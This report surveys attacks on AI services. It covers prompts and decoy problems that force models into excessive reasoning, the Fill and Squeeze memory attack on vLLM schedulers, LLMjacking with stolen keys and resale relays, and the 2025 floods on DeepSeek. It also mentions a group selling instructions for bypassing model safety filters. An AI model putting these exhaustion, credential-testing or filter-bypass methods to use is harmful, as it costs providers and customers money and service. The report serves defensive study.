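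The experiment covered eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 and an OpenAI reasoning model. For four of them, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt whose answer reached the experiment's limit of 4,096 tokens. The other four took up to 100,000. At the time, the search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model. The prompts seldom worked on other models, except those trained on the same set of example answers, so an attacker would usually have to repeat the search for each target.

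According to the abstract, the attack can cut a service's throughput to 1% of normal. The researchers measured this on servers they ran themselves, although the abstract mentions it alongside the tests of commercial models. They sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries, in June and July 2025, and reported the problem to the providers that October.

One of their servers was also very weak. It ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, which are made for home computers. At ten malicious requests a minute, each of the first 40 added about four minutes to the delay, and after 80 the server ran out of memory and requests began to fail. Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server still slowed markedly with a limit of 256 tokens, and only a limit of 128 kept it stable. But ten answers of 256 tokens a minute is only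 43 tokens a second, less than one slot writes in the example above. These results therefore reflect the server's capacity more than how well output limits would protect a commercial service.

A second test used hardware closer to professional equipment, running a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Huawei Ascend processors. The server handled requests strictly in order of arrival, and ten malicious requests a minute were again enough to overwhelm it. A detector that looked for repeated phrases delayed the overload by only a few dozen requests, because the long answers were rambling but did not repeat phrases exactly.

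### Attacking the scheduler

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that long answers alone do little harm to other users on a modern system. Most such systems use continuous batching, in which the processor generates one token for each answer in progress, then another for each, and admits a waiting request as soon as any answer finishes. A short question therefore doesn't have to wait for a long answer to end. In the paper's test with 16 slots for answers in progress, between half and three-quarters of the requests were malicious, yet other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first word of an answer.

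This is consistent with the queueing example. Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument for this protection assumes that the service has spare slots and memory. In the example, the attacker does little harm until all the slots are taken, and then that assumption no longer holds.

A server can run out of memory before it runs out of slots, because the intermediate results stored for each answer grow with every token. Wang and colleagues designed the Fill and Squeeze attack to exploit this. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer of a service running vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, on its default settings. All customers share one pool of memory, and the scheduler admits requests strictly in order.

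In the "fill" stage, the attacker requests long answers until the service's memory is nearly full. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it must wait, including short ones that would fit. In the "squeeze" stage, small additional requests push the memory over its limit. The scheduler then interrupts the answer it most recently started and discards its stored results. To resume that answer, the service must reprocess the prompt and everything written so far, so a few extra tokens from the attacker can force it to redo thousands.

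The attacker can't see how full the memory is but can estimate it from the pauses between tokens in an answer, which lengthen as the memory fills. To do this, the attacker must first practice on a system with the same type of processor and model.

The table shows the average wait for the first word on a server with one graphics processor, and the attacker's bill at typical API prices. ExtendAttack, an earlier method, produces long answers without monitoring the server's memory.

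| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Bill for Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s | $0.75 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | $0.95 |

The new attack was far more harmful on the first two models, but on the third the older attack did more damage and cost less, at $0.85. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the earlier attacks "largely ineffective". A simple attack can also fill a small server's memory if the answers are long enough.

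The attack failed when the researchers added capacity by spreading the model over eight processors and kept the attack at the same strength. It also failed against Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to end its answers sooner. With an industry partner, the researchers observed a production system to check whether the pauses between tokens still revealed how full its memory was. The estimates were right 77% of the time with one copy of the model and 68% with two, compared with 87% in the laboratory. This supports the method of estimating memory use, but the researchers did not test the attack itself on a commercial service.

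### Caps, budgets and fair scheduling

Three common controls would affect the attacker in the queueing example differently. The limits below are illustrative.

| Control | Slots the original attack now fills | What it takes to fill 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 requests a minute |
| Answers capped at 4,000 tokens | 4 | About 23 requests a minute |
| 10,000 output tokens a minute per account | About 3 | 9 accounts |
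| Fair scheduling between accounts | Only those that other customers leave free | Many accounts |

A cap on output spreads an attack over more requests, which makes it easier for a rate limiter to detect, though the attacker still needs the same number of tokens. The cap only helps if it is low enough. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues of a service with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle. The 30,000-token answers in the example would also fit under that cap.

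A compute budget limits the total work one account can request. With a budget of 10,000 tokens a minute, a customer could still get 20 ordinary answers each minute, while a single 30,000-token answer would use up three minutes' allowance. The budget must count hidden reasoning, or an attacker could use a great deal of computing power without exceeding it.

Fair scheduling shares out capacity when there isn't enough for everyone. The scheduler favours accounts that have recently received less, and interrupts a long answer after a set number of tokens so that others can have a turn. In the example, if ordinary demand rose to 80 slots, the attacker would be left with 20. Li and colleagues tested a version with turns of 1,024 tokens, and it kept their server running against a single attacker. They warn that the server could still become congested if several accounts attacked together. An attacker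 who spreads 30 answers over 30 accounts needs only one slot per account, so dividing capacity equally among accounts offers much less protection.

Changes to the serving program can help prevent attacks from exhausting memory. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting how much memory each customer may hold, and letting small requests go ahead of a large one that doesn't fit. Sending the answer in larger pieces would hide the pauses that the attacker relies on. To counter decoy problems, Kumar and colleagues propose using only the user's question to decide how much reasoning to allow, before the model reads any outside material.

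Strict caps and frequent interruptions also make the service worse for honest customers, such as a mathematician or programmer who needs a 30,000-token answer. Providers can reduce the problem by giving established customers larger budgets, as Anthropic does, though attackers may then try to steal those customers' accounts.

### When the victim pays the bill

A "denial of wallet" attack drives up a service's costs, and who pays depends on how the service charges. If it charges per token, the attacker pays, unless the API key is stolen. On a free or flat-rate plan, the provider pays, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could multiply the loss by using several subscriptions.

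Decoy problems shift the cost to companies that build applications on someone else's model. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5's reasoning rose from 560 to 3,610 tokens on one set of questions. If a company's free assistant used GPT-5 to answer 10,000 such questions a day, all drawing on a page that contained a decoy, its daily bill for reasoning would rise from $56 to $361 at the price they used, $10 per million tokens. The attacker would pay nothing after planting the decoy, and limiting requests per user would not help, because every question would come from a genuine user.

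A spending limit would cap the bill, but the assistant would stop working once the company reached it. An alert for a sudden rise in the cost per question would give the company a chance to find and remove the page before then.

### Evidence outside research

It is unclear whether anyone has used such requests to disrupt a commercial AI service outside research. Kumar and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Manu and colleagues all report experiments, and none of them identifies a real outage or inflated bill that an attacker caused in this way. Their tests on commercial models show that prompts can make those models do excessive work, but not that a few customers could bring down the service.

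An attack of this kind could also be hard to tell from a surge in popularity. To identify one, the provider would need records of the tokens, including hidden reasoning, and computing time each account used. In a decoy attack, those records would lead to the innocent user who asked the question, so investigators would also need to know which pages and files the model had read.

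## Stolen keys and resold access, 2024 to 2026

Theft of access to AI models is much better documented than attempts to exhaust them. Thieves use a stolen API key themselves or sell the access to others. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for this in 2024, from "large language model" and "hijacking". Many reported cases involve the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out models alongside ordinary servers. One stolen cloud credential can therefore give a thief access to several companies' models, even if the account's owner has never used them.

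### Where keys leak

Developers often store an API key in the program that uses it or in a file next to it, so publishing the code can expose the key. Public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub are one source of stolen credentials, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), a news account of a report by Google and its security business Mandiant. Attackers also take over login sessions that are already open.

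*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes Sysdig's first case, in which intruders broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They got in through a flaw catalogued in 2021, copied the cloud credentials they found there, and used them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

Software that holds keys for several AI services and chooses between them is a more valuable target. Attackers sometimes exploit flaws in these routing programs, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *SQL injection in proxy API key verification*, an advisory from the software developer BerriAI, concerns one such flaw and is cited in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relays. A model may also reveal keys that it memorised from its training data. *Practical Secrets Extraction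 against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports recovering such credentials from three publicly deployed models.

Some owners connect a model server to the internet without a password, so an intruder can use it without stealing a key. The intruder can use the owner's processors if the server runs a freely available model, or spend the owner's money if it forwards requests to a commercial service.

### Testing what a key can buy

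Someone with many stolen keys has to find out which still work. The intruders in Brucato's case had a script that could check credentials for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. It sent Bedrock a request with an invalid setting, and the type of error showed whether the credential had access to the model. The model never wrote an answer, so the test added nothing to the owner's bill.

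The script also checked whether the owner was recording prompts and answers. Amazon's standard activity log showed that someone had called a model but not what they asked, and customers had to turn on fuller logging themselves. By September 2024, some attackers were turning that fuller logging off and trying to activate models the owner had never requested, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). Brucato had already warned that the short form Amazon required for some models was a "speed bump" and not a security measure.

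More recent tools also estimate what an account is worth. O RLY CYBER (2026), a social media account that summarises security research, described findings by the monitoring company Datadog about thieves who tested Amazon credentials with tiny prompts and limited the answers to four tokens. Some of the thieves' tools looked specifically for Claude models and checked how much credit the account had.

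### Relays and their customers

A relay is a proxy that lets many buyers share a pool of keys. A buyer sends requests to the relay's address, usually with a password from the relay's operator. The relay picks a key from the pool, forwards the request to the AI service and passes back the answer. The service bills the key's owner. Buyers never see the keys, so they can't use them without the relay. When an owner cancels one key, the relay can switch to another.

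The requests in Brucato's case carried the label of OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source relay program. Brucato took this as a sign that the thieves meant to sell access, but the evidence is at best suggestive, because people can also use the program to manage their own keys. The program does not use Amazon keys whose owners record prompts. The stated reason is privacy, but this also makes thefts harder to investigate.

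By 2026 some criminals specialised in breaking in and others in selling the access. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Mandiant and Google's threat researchers, calls the sellers' relays "LLM Mixers". Sugue describes one seller who offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single victim. The seller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in $1 million, so the victim may have lost far more than the seller earned. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) names a service with the same price, Jet Night, and reports that Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

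About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig recorded in 2024 were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character, and most of these conversations were sexual. One person asked for help with a puzzle, and another was working on a university project in Russia, where Amazon and others had restricted their services after the invasion of Ukraine. But Sysdig could read prompts only from attackers who had not checked for logging, and more careful criminals may use stolen access differently.

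"Shadow APIs" are unofficial relays that resell access to leading models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes their growth to buyers who can't afford the official price or who live where the developer doesn't offer the model, and points to researchers in China as likely customers. Companies that copy models also use relays, to hide who is collecting the answers. Official terms forbid this kind of resale, but a reseller may have paid for the accounts, so a low price is a warning sign and not proof of theft. The buyer may also get a cheaper model than the one advertised, which is the deception the paper's title refers to. Because every request passes through the relay, its operator can read whatever the buyer sends.

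### What a theft costs the victim

Sysdig's first estimate, "over $46,000" a day, is a worst case and not a bill that anyone received. Brucato assumed that a thief used Claude 2 at the maximum rate Amazon allowed, 500,000 tokens a minute, around the clock in four of Amazon's regions. Input cost $0.008 per thousand tokens and output $0.024, and Brucato used the average, $0.016:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

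The simple average weights input and output tokens equally. The same calculation would give $23,040 if all the tokens were input and $69,120 if all were output. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, which raises the share of cheaper input tokens, so heavy role-play would probably cost less than Brucato's figure for the same number of tokens.

In September 2024 Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a thief using Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. It reasoned that the cost might be two or three times the earlier estimate, which gives a range of about $92,000 to $138,000. Sysdig also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July 2024. But of the roughly 85,000 requests it detected over several months, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. These two bursts made up nearly nine-tenths of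 the total, so the tenfold figure is a poor guide to how fast the trade was growing.

Google's report includes charges from real incidents. Mandiant found cases in which charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations accumulated $1 million before they cut off the thief, according to Muncaster. In one case an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. These are probably among the worst thefts, since companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss, but they show that bills on the scale of Sysdig's worst case now occur.

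### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public account of a reselling group comes from a lawsuit Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It sued ten unidentified people over the theft of access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it rents OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, the court unsealed the case in January 2025 and let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

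Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Members collected customers' credentials from public sources and sold access together with instructions for bypassing the safety filters. Providers often offered several levels of service and payment. Some users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The defendants generated "thousands of harmful images", according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

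That complaint, filed on 27 February 2025, named four people. Microsoft alleges that they played these parts:

| Defendant | Apparent residence | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") | Iran | Controlled the code and website of a tool called de3u, and stolen Azure keys |
| Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") | Hong Kong | Had a version of the relay program for Google's cloud, with apparently stolen Google keys |
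| Alan Krysiak ("Drago") | United Kingdom | Had relay addresses, stolen credentials and a version of the relay for Azure and other services |
| Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") | Vietnam | Controlled similar relays and credentials |

Brucato had seen this relay program's label in 2024. Anyone can download the program, so this does not show that the two cases are connected. Microsoft had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect but kept the right to bring them again. Three of the seven defendants it described as users did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

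After the seizure, several people whom Microsoft suspected of belonging to the group wrote to the company's lawyers to blame others. One email described a relay with over 3,500 users and suggested that the operation might have taken millions of dollars' worth of service from Azure. The sender may have had inside knowledge, but also had an obvious reason to make a rival look important, and Microsoft did not adopt either figure.

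The case seems to have disrupted the group without yet leading to a public judgment, arrest or sentence. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, reports only the seizure of domains, which it says cut off the group's revenue. The same list mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two phishing operations, so Microsoft would probably have added a similar result here. The named defendants are apparently in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam, so a civil court in Virginia could take away their websites much more easily than it could make them pay damages.

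### Scans for exposed models

From late 2025, security companies used honeypots to measure how often people searched for unprotected AI servers. Honeypots are decoys that have no real users and record whoever contacts them. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys imitating Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The company identified two campaigns among these sessions.

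One campaign tried to trick servers into connecting to a machine the attacker controlled, and did not aim to steal model access. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that the campaign used a security-testing service and peaked over Christmas. Some of the traffic may therefore have come from researchers or bounty hunters looking for flaws.

The other campaign is more relevant to stolen access. It tried the names of more than 70 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find misconfigured proxies that would pass requests on to paid services, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). GreyNoise, quoted in *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, judged that a professional group had sent about 80,000 requests to build lists of targets.

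Pillar Security linked similar scanning to a shop that resold access. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 sessions at the company's honeypots in December 2025 and January 2026. The decoys imitated exposed models and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to files and other software. Through such a server, an intruder might reach a company's data as well as its computing power. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three connected actors who between them found exposed servers, checked that they worked and sold the access. The access sold at a discount of 40% to 60%, according to mrdecentralize (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar traced the operation to someone who used the names Hecker, Sakuya and LiveGamer101.

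An alias is a much weaker identification than the names in Microsoft's complaint. Nearly a year earlier, Microsoft had described a commercial operation devoted to stealing AI access for resale, so Hackread goes too far in calling this one the first documented. The evidence of a shop supplied by scans for exposed servers was new.

Many headlines attributed all 35,000 sessions to this one operation, but Cohen and Fogel say they came from "multiple threat actors". The daily average is also uncertain, because news accounts gave 972 sessions a day, which would mean 36 days of recording, while Pillar reports 40 days on its own page, or 875 sessions a day.

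A session is roughly one visit to a decoy, and each company decides how to group connections into visits. A session shows that somebody's software found the address and tried something there, but it isn't evidence of theft, because a decoy has no paying customers to steal from. One scanner can produce thousands of sessions, so the number of sessions is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The total also depends on how many decoys a company runs and how convincing they are. The counts below therefore measure different things, and adding them up or reading them as a trend would be a mistake.

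| Source | Period | What it counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | Several months of 2024 | Attackers' requests to Bedrock | Over 85,000 |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions at decoy Ollama servers | 91,403 |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions at decoy AI servers | 35,000 |
| Sugue | Under eight hours in one incident | Model calls using a victim's account | Over 500,000 |

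Only the last row describes confirmed large-scale use of a victim's account. The honeypot counts are still a useful warning that strangers will probably find an unprotected server.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is a key that expires soon after its owner gets it. A key that lasts an hour is of little use by the time someone finds it in published code. In a case that FortiGuard Labs, a team of security researchers, described in September 2026, the thief had a long-lived Amazon key with full administrator rights, according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用*. A short-lived key with permission to use only one model would have been much less useful to the thief, but it would not have stopped an intruder who controlled the server that requests new keys.

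Administrator rights also let a thief create new credentials. One attacker in Google's report repeatedly created accounts for software to use, deleted them soon after, and watched the victim's billing page to track the cost of the calls. Cancelling the original key might not shut out such an attacker. This is one reason Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident, even before a large bill arrives.

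Spending caps work no matter how the thief got in, provided the thief can't raise them. A $500 cap would stop charges of $100,000 a day in roughly seven minutes. But, as Brucato pointed out, a thief who uses up a customer's quota also locks the customer out. A low cap makes that easier. Separate limits for each key and each model reduce the problem, because the theft of one key leaves the others working. An alert without a cap is a weaker defence, since half a million calls can go through overnight before anyone reads the alert.

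With automatic revocation, software searches public code for strings that look like keys and cancels any real ones it finds. GBHackers (2025) recommends continuous scanning and immediate cancellation. The method is fast, but it misses keys copied from places the scanner can't search, such as a private server. Canceling a key can also break a customer's product without warning, so the customer needs a quick way to install a new one.

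### Who should bear the loss

The case for charging the customer is that only the customer can keep the key secret. The provider ran the model, and a request made with a stolen key looks the same to the provider as a legitimate one. If providers forgave every disputed bill, customers would have less reason to be careful, and some would dispute charges for their own use.

But the provider sets the default limits and can see when an account's use suddenly rises a thousandfold. It also charges more for a token than it spends to produce one, so a provider that collects the whole bill for a stolen key may profit from the theft. US credit card law offers a precedent. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud, but it does not cover stolen API keys.

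The customer's case seems strongest where the thief turned on a service the customer had never used, as in several incidents in Google's report. The customer had no reason to watch spending on that service, and the provider could have required a second confirmation or started the account on a low limit. The case is weakest where the customer published a key and ignored an available cap.

It is hard to tell how providers settle these disputes in practice. The losses Muncaster and Sugue report are the charges thieves ran up, and a victim who negotiated a refund would have paid less.

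## The January 2025 attacks on DeepSeek and the floods that followed

In January 2025, attackers tried to shut down the service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. On 20 January it had released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 but much cheaper, and a week later its app was the most popular free app in Apple's store. On the evening of 27 January, China time, DeepSeek's website and API started to fail. Just after midnight, the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks".

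DeepSeek gave no details and did not answer questions from TechTarget (2025). Most of the public evidence comes from two Chinese security companies, Qi An Xin and NSFOCUS. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published the findings of Qi An Xin's laboratory XLab in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and, a day later, in *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). NSFOCUS, which sells protection against floods, published its account in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025).

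### The timeline

The table sets both firms' observations beside DeepSeek's actions, in China time. The times of DeepSeek's notices come from its status log, DeepSeek (2025).

| Date | XLab | NSFOCUS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–13 January | Suspected proxy attacks on five days | None reported | – |
| 20 January | Reflection attacks begin | One wave against the chat site at 23:21 | Releases R1 |
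| 22–26 January | Mainly reflection attacks | One wave against the chat site, two against the API | – |
| 27 January | Mainly proxy attacks | Third wave against the API at 18:09 | Reports a problem at 21:33 |
| 28 January | Peak from 03:00 to 04:00, with password guessing | Waves at 13:12 and 15:01 against the main site, API and chat site | Limits registration at 00:19, changes its address |
| 30 January | Two botnets, at 01:00 and 02:00 | None reported | – |

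The proxy attacks were application-layer attacks, the kind that Anonymous Sudan had sold. The reflection attacks used several protocols, including one that synchronises clocks and one that helps household devices find each other. According to NSFOCUS, the three waves against the API lasted an average of 35 minutes, and the first two against the chat site lasted over an hour.

Two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, attacked DeepSeek on 30 January. XLab traced their orders to 16 control servers and told Global Times that attack commands had increased more than 100-fold since 28 January. These commands tell hacked devices whom to attack, and their number is a poor measure of attack traffic. XLab had described the 28 January attacks as mainly proxy traffic, which needs no botnet, so it was probably comparing the new total with a very small one. RapperBot's operators also limited most customers to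 60 seconds per attack, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), so an hour-long flood could take 60 commands.

XLab thought the botnets made the attacks even harder to defend against. The botnets may have added a lot of traffic, but most of it was probably cruder than the proxy attacks. Antiy, another Chinese security company, examined samples of HailBot and RapperBot in *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*. The newer version of HailBot had eight ways to flood a target, none of which used complete web requests. RapperBot had nine, only one of which used them.

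### Where the accounts differ

The two firms differ most about 27 and 28 January, when the service failed. XLab saw mainly application-layer attacks, while NSFOCUS reported only reflection attacks. They may have been watching from different places. A company that monitors the third-party servers used in reflection attacks can see those floods without seeing the web requests an attacker sends through proxies.

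XLab's account also changed. On 29 January it said that proxy attacks began on 3 January and reflection attacks came later. The next day one of its experts said the attacks had begun with reflection. A third company, 360, supports XLab's first version. Its experts told Guo and Ma, in *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*, that light proxy attacks came first, that reflection attacks were added on 20 January, and that heavy proxy attacks started around midday on 27 January and continued into the night.

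If a flood caused the outage, it was more likely the proxy attacks. At 18:09 on 27 January, NSFOCUS saw the start of the third and last wave before the outage. The three waves averaged 35 minutes, or 105 minutes in total, so even if the third took up all of that time, it had ended by 19:55. DeepSeek reported no problem until 21:33. Disruption can outlast a flood, but the proxy attacks were still going on then. None of the three companies gave the volume of traffic or the number of requests per second, so outsiders can't compare the attacks with what DeepSeek's systems could handle.

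### How much was real demand

DeepSeek would probably have struggled that week without any attack. Antiy, which had no doubt that the attacks were real, wrote that user growth had already kept the company's systems close to their limits before the floods pushed them past those limits. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told Raywood in *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch* that DeepSeek might have failed to cope with legitimate traffic and presented the outage as an attack.

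Pandagle reports in *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* that DeepSeek's website had already gone down on 14 January and that R1's API had problems on 26 January. The first outage came before R1's release, so the rush to try the new model can't explain it. It also came a day after one of the suspected proxy attacks that XLab reported, and NSFOCUS recorded a wave of attacks on the API on the same day as the API problems. But with attacks on so many days, some would have fallen close to an outage by chance.

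DeepSeek kept the incident open for 11 days and 17 hours, until 8 February. That was nine days after the last attack in either firm's timeline, which suggests that DeepSeek faced later attacks, a lasting shortage of capacity, or both. DeepSeek posted no new notice for almost 22 hours after the botnet waves in the early hours of 30 January, which were supposedly the worst of the campaign.

Observations by three companies make it very likely that someone attacked DeepSeek, but how much of the disruption the attacks caused is still unknown. DeepSeek could have shown this by publishing how many requests it received each hour and how many came from addresses or accounts it judged hostile, but its log ends without an explanation.

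### Limiting registration and changing address

DeepSeek's website first announced a pause in new registrations, then displayed a banner saying that registration "may be busy", according to CyberScoop's *DeepSeek AI claims services are facing ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* (2025). For a time the company accepted only Chinese mobile numbers. Jitterbit's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* reports that it later lifted the restriction.

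Limiting registration doesn't stop a reflection attack, because the attacker doesn't need an account. The limit would have helped against attackers who opened accounts in bulk, and equally against a rush of genuine users from abroad. A shortage of capacity would be a simpler explanation for the limit than the one given by Bill Conner of Jitterbit, a software company, who thought that DeepSeek was trying to avoid regulatory scrutiny.

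DeepSeek also moved its service to a new internet address early on 28 January. This can give brief relief, because a flood aimed at the old address misses. But the company has to publish the new address in the DNS, where attackers can look it up too. NSFOCUS saw new waves at 13:12 that day, up to 13 hours after the change, and took them as evidence of "high tactical literacy". That seems to overstate the skill involved, since looking up an address takes seconds and a tool aimed at the site's name would follow the change automatically. According to 360, the botnet attacks two days later forced DeepSeek to add another address.

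### Filtering a flood before it arrives

More reliable defences filter the traffic at an internet provider or a specialist company, before it reaches the victim. Once a flood has filled the victim's link to the internet, filtering on the victim's own equipment can't help, because legitimate requests no longer get through to it.

Reflection attacks are relatively easy to filter. Replies from clock servers, for example, carry a recognisable port number (a label showing which kind of program sent the data). A chatbot's web servers have little reason to accept these replies, so an upstream network can discard them without examining each one closely.

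The specialist also needs enough capacity to receive the flood. Large companies announce the same address from many cities, and internet routing sends each part of the flood to a nearby city. Cloudflare has 500,000 gigabits per second of capacity spread over more than 330 cities. A flood in November 2025 reached 31,400 gigabits per second, according to Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*. If spread evenly, a flood that size would use about 6% of Cloudflare's capacity, but floods are rarely even, and a single city could receive far more than its share.

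Such defences need to run automatically. Cloudflare observed record-size attacks that lasted only 35 seconds, which is too short for an engineer to respond. The defences also fail if an attacker finds the address of the company's own servers and sends traffic there directly. A company that moves behind a filter should change that address, keep the new one private, and accept connections only from the filtering service.

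To filter out application-layer attacks, a defender has to judge who is sending the requests. In the third quarter of 2025, nearly 70% of such attacks on Cloudflare's customers came from botnets it already knew. About 20% came from fake browsers or had other suspicious features. The rest included floods of requests to login pages. These figures cover only attacks that Cloudflare recognised, so they exclude any flood it mistook for ordinary traffic.

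Antiy also recommends running a service from several regions, so that losing one does not take down the rest. This is harder for an AI company than for a news site because each region needs its own specialised processors.

### An open database in the same week

On 29 January the cloud-security company Wiz revealed that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations and API keys in plain text. Anyone who found it could have run commands on it and, depending on its settings, copied other files from the server.

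Gal Nagli and other researchers at Wiz had started by listing about 30 public addresses under DeepSeek's name. Most led to ordinary pages such as the chatbot and the documentation, but two also accepted connections meant for a database. The researchers found the database within minutes. They looked at its contents without trying to extract files from the server, then told DeepSeek, which promptly closed it.

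The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but that doesn't show when the database became public. Wiz didn't report whether anyone else had found it. Since the search took minutes and required no special access, DeepSeek had good reason to treat the exposed keys as stolen.

ANY.RUN, a company that analyses malicious software, thought the exposure was unlikely to be connected with the floods, although some readers had linked them. Nothing published since suggests a connection. The open database put confidential data at risk whether or not floods were threatening the service's availability. Xiao Xinguang, Antiy's chairman, warned that attackers can use a flood to hide an intrusion, but told Guo and Ma that he had no evidence to judge whether this had happened to DeepSeek.

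### Did the attack come from the United States?

The accusation that America was behind the attacks later entered diplomacy, and it draws on several kinds of evidence. The most striking is that all the addresses used in the password guessing were American, as XLab told Global Times. But half were exits of virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, so they don't show where the users were. XLab did not say whether the other half were home computers, rented servers or hacked devices.

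The people guessing passwords may have had no connection with those who sent the floods. The guessing began at 03:00 on 28 January, less than three hours after DeepSeek limited registration, and XLab suggested that the limits on foreign users might explain it. People who could no longer open an account, or who wanted to sell access to others, would have had a reason to break into existing accounts.

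The sources of the proxy attacks were mostly in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. NSFOCUS located 20% of the attack infrastructure it observed in the United States, 17% in Britain, 9% in Australia and the other 54% elsewhere. Even the US share is weak evidence of where the attackers were, because NSFOCUS saw mainly reflection attacks. The locations therefore show where badly configured third-party servers are, and the United States has many servers.

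XLab also noted that the peak between 03:00 and 04:00 in Beijing fell between 14:00 and 15:00 on the US East Coast, and took this as a sign that the attack crossed borders and might be aimed at overseas users. The seven start times NSFOCUS listed do not fit that idea well. All seven fall between 11:18 and 23:21 in China, and five of them fall between midnight and 05:10 on the East Coast. Neither pattern identifies the attackers, who could schedule a flood for any hour.

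Antiy looked for clues inside the two botnet programs, RapperBot and HailBot, which both descend from Mirai. Three Americans wrote Mirai and used it to build a botnet from cameras, routers and video recorders with weak passwords. Its source code has been public since 2016, so criminals anywhere can adapt it. Early copies of RapperBot contained a link to an obscure American rapper's video, and Xiao described its makers as a criminal group with some American cultural background. HailBot displays the words "hail china mainland", which Antiy took as a clumsy attempt to frame China. Either reference could be a disguise, but Antiy treated only the Chinese one that way. Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* reports that some copies of HailBot display a different message.

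### RapperBot and the Oregon case

Xiao turned out to be right about RapperBot. On 6 August 2025, investigators searched the home of Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old in Oregon, and took control of the botnet. Prosecutors charged him on 19 August (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*). The botnet had 65,000 to 95,000 hacked devices, and its attacks commonly reached 2,000 to 3,000 gigabits per second.

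Elliott Peterson, who had earlier pursued Anonymous Sudan, investigated the case and again followed the payments. An internet provider in Arizona was hosting one of the botnet's control servers. The customer had paid through PayPal, whose records led to Foltz's email account. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Foltz then admitted running the botnet and sharing the profits equally with a partner he knew only as "Slaykings". The partner's country is unknown.

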